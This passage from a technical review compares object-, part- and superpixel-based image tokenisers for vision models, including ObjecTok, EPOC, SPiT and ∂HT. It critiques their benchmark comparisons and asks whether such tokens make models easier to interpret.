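The table lacks the most useful comparison, which is with the same model given the same training but no object tokens. ObjecTok was trained on newer data than LLaVA-1.5, including the instruction set from LLaVA's successor, so some of its gain over LLaVA-1.5 may come from that data.

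Wang and colleagues also report that POPE scores stayed stable on images where the segmentation model was less confident. But they measured confidence by the most confident mask in each image, and an image can have one clear mask and a poor one for the object in the question. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the model performs with a bad mask.

### Parts, superpixels and relations

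Chen and colleagues prefer parts to whole objects, by analogy with the word pieces in text. Their segmentation method, EPOC, uses a small network to estimate how likely each pixel is to lie on a boundary. It then treats these estimates as heights in a landscape, where boundaries are ridges. Simulated water rises from the low areas, and EPOC draws a border where two pools meet. EPOC assigns every pixel to a region, whereas SAM can leave gaps. A threshold controls the number of starting pools, and so how fine the parts are.

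EPOC's network has 3.7 million parameters, compared with 641 million for the largest SAM. EPOC processed up to 17.1 images per second on a machine where SAM processed 0.4. EPOC works at a quarter of the image's resolution, so it can miss fine details such as hair or small print.

Chen and colleagues compared tokenisers by their "monosemanticity" score, the share of tokens that lie inside a single annotated region. With enough tokens, methods that divide the image into parts or superpixels could exceed 90%. Models that segment whole objects mostly stayed below 60%, partly because they recognise only a fixed list of categories. However, to allow some tolerance, each token is shrunk by 25 pixels before it is scored. By the printed definition, a token so narrow that it disappears automatically counts as lying inside a single region, which favours methods with many small tokens.

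They then trained VLMs with language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. EPOC and SLIC, which forms superpixels by colour and position, matched or beat the best results from small patches with far fewer tokens. Whole-object tokens beat large patches but never reached that level. SLIC's regions follow annotated outlines less closely than EPOC's, so its success suggests that much of the benefit comes from not wasting tokens on uniform areas rather than from matching objects.

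These systems use regions only after an encoder has processed the image as square patches. Superpixel tokenisers replace the patches with superpixels. *Superpixel Tokenization for Vision Transformers* (2024) computes an embedding for every pixel and combines the embeddings within each superpixel. Aasan, Kolbjørnsen and colleagues (2024), in *A Spitting Image*, merge each pixel with its most similar neighbour, then repeatedly merge the resulting regions in the same way. Four rounds give about as many tokens as 16-pixel patches do. Their model, SPiT, resamples each region's bounding box to a fixed-size square and blanks out everything outside the region. It adds a histogram of the region's coordinates, which encodes position and shape, and another of its brightness gradients, which encodes texture.

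SPiT reached 80% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as an ordinary vision transformer. Without the texture histogram, its accuracy fell to 76%, probably because resampling an irregular region destroys some of its texture. SPiT processed about 19% fewer images per second in training than the standard model.

SPiT's merging rule can't learn from the model's errors. Aasan, Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Hierarchical Visual Tokenization*, fix this with ∂HT, which merges regions by learned features and passes a training signal back through the merging. It keeps merging until one region covers the whole image, then chooses among the levels by minimising

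IC = −2 log L + penalty

L is high when the pixels in each region resemble the region's average, and the penalty rises with the number of small regions. A clear sky can therefore become a single token, while a crowd takes many. ∂HT raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.9% to 83.2% in base-size models trained from scratch. In small models, the gain was 0.1 points.

Kalibhat and colleagues use the tokens least like patches. A segmentation model supplies one token per object. A second model predicts relations between pairs of objects, such as "sitting on", and these become tokens too. They trained a transformer on these tokens to match COCO images with captions. They also increased the attention between tokens linked by the second model, and between neighbouring objects.

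One of Kalibhat and colleagues' tests offers two captions that differ only in which object has which property, so guessing gives 50%. The object-token model scored 66.2%, compared with 65.9% for a fine-tuned CLIP and 53.9% for a vision transformer that they say saw the same data. The large gap to the vision transformer isn't a fair measure of the tokens, because the segmentation and relation models had their own training, which included images from COCO and, for the relation model, from the collection behind this test.

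The links also mattered when the model had to pick the right caption from five with different word orders. It scored 56.8% with the extra attention and 17.2% without it, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. Kalibhat and colleagues suspect that the tokens alone don't show how they relate. For example, a model that receives "dog", "rock" and "sitting on" as three separate tokens still has to infer which is sitting on which.

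| Tokeniser | Unit | Extra cost | Where square patches remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjecTok | whole objects | a segmentation model and a second encoder | in both encoders and in the language model's input |
| EPOC | mostly parts | a small boundary detector | in the image encoder |
| SPiT and ∂HT | regions of similar pixels | grouping, and training or fine-tuning the model | nowhere |
| Kalibhat and colleagues | objects and relations | a segmentation and a relation model | not in the trained transformer |

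### Whether object tokens are easier to interpret

When an object has its own token, that token is an obvious place to apply a lens or patch an activation. A whole-object tokeniser that worked perfectly would remove the fragmentation at the input. The advantage is smaller in ObjecTok because the same object also appears in the patch tokens. An ablation has to remove both copies, as with InternVL's two views.

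These tokenisers still require a choice of level (wheel, car or traffic), because they place each pixel in only one region. If each token covers a whole car, the wheel has no token of its own. If each token covers a part, the car is again spread over several tokens, though often few enough to test every combination, and the researcher still has to find out whether the model links a wheel to its own car or to the one beside it. ∂HT chooses the level automatically, using a criterion that favours uniform regions and is unrelated to the researcher's question.

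Segmentation errors are also harder to undo than errors in grouping patches. If a clustering method merges two dogs, a researcher can regroup the patch tokens, but if a tokeniser merges the dogs and averages their features, the model never receives them separately. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tokens discard the spatial structure inside each region.

A token that follows an object's outline may still contain information from outside the object. Chen and colleagues average features that an encoder's attention layers have already mixed. Alpha-CLIP receives the surroundings along with the mask, so an ObjecTok token may contain context as well. SPiT's tokens initially contain only information from their own regions, but attention mixes them from the first layer on. The monosemanticity score can't detect this outside information, because it measures which pixels a token covers and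 not what the model represents in it.

Most of the evaluations concern accuracy, perplexity or retrieval, but Aasan and colleagues also tested SPiT's attribution maps. As a control, they trained a model on random irregular regions. They measured comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the model's output when the highest-scoring parts are removed, and sufficiency, which is the drop when only those parts are kept. A faithful map has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Each cell gives comprehensiveness first, then sufficiency.

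| Attribution method | Square patches | Random regions | Superpixels (SPiT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention flow | 0.160 / 0.664 | 0.223 / 0.685 | 0.259 / 0.558 |
| main components of the tokens | 0.206 / 0.710 | 0.209 / 0.691 | 0.256 / 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.244 / 0.543 | 0.236 / 0.591 | 0.244 / 0.520 |

Attention flow, which traces influence through the attention layers, produced clearly more faithful maps with superpixels. Almost two thirds of the gain in comprehensiveness also appeared with random regions, so that part can't come from following the image's content. The gain in sufficiency depended on superpixels, as did nearly all of the gain for the second method.

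LIME is a useful check because it doesn't use the model's tokens. It hides separately computed superpixels in many copies of the image and fits a simple model to the predictions. LIME's explanations scored the same on comprehensiveness for the square-patch model and SPiT, and only slightly better on sufficiency for SPiT. This suggests that superpixel tokens mainly improve maps drawn from the tokens themselves, and that SPiT's predictions aren't much easier to explain by other means.

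SPiT also did well with TokenCut. On one dataset its best F-score was 0.771, compared with 0.672 for a DINO model. But DINO reached 0.755 after a further step refined its outlines, so most of the difference may come from sharper edges.

Neither test shows whether a token represents one object, or whether the model distinguishes between two similar objects. Finding out would require applying the probes and interventions used on patch tokens to two models that differ only in their tokeniser. None of the evaluations described here makes this comparison.

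Researchers also can't use new tokenisers to explain existing models. Aasan and colleagues found that a vision transformer trained on square patches performed poorly when they gave it irregular regions, so one can't just swap the tokeniser and study the same network. ∂HT partly avoids this problem. Its tokeniser first learns to leave the image almost unchanged, and fine-tuning then adapts a pretrained model to the new regions. This raised one base-size model's ImageNet accuracy from 82.6% to 83.9%, but it also changed the model's weights, so researchers still have to work with patches to study how the original network represents an object such as a mug.
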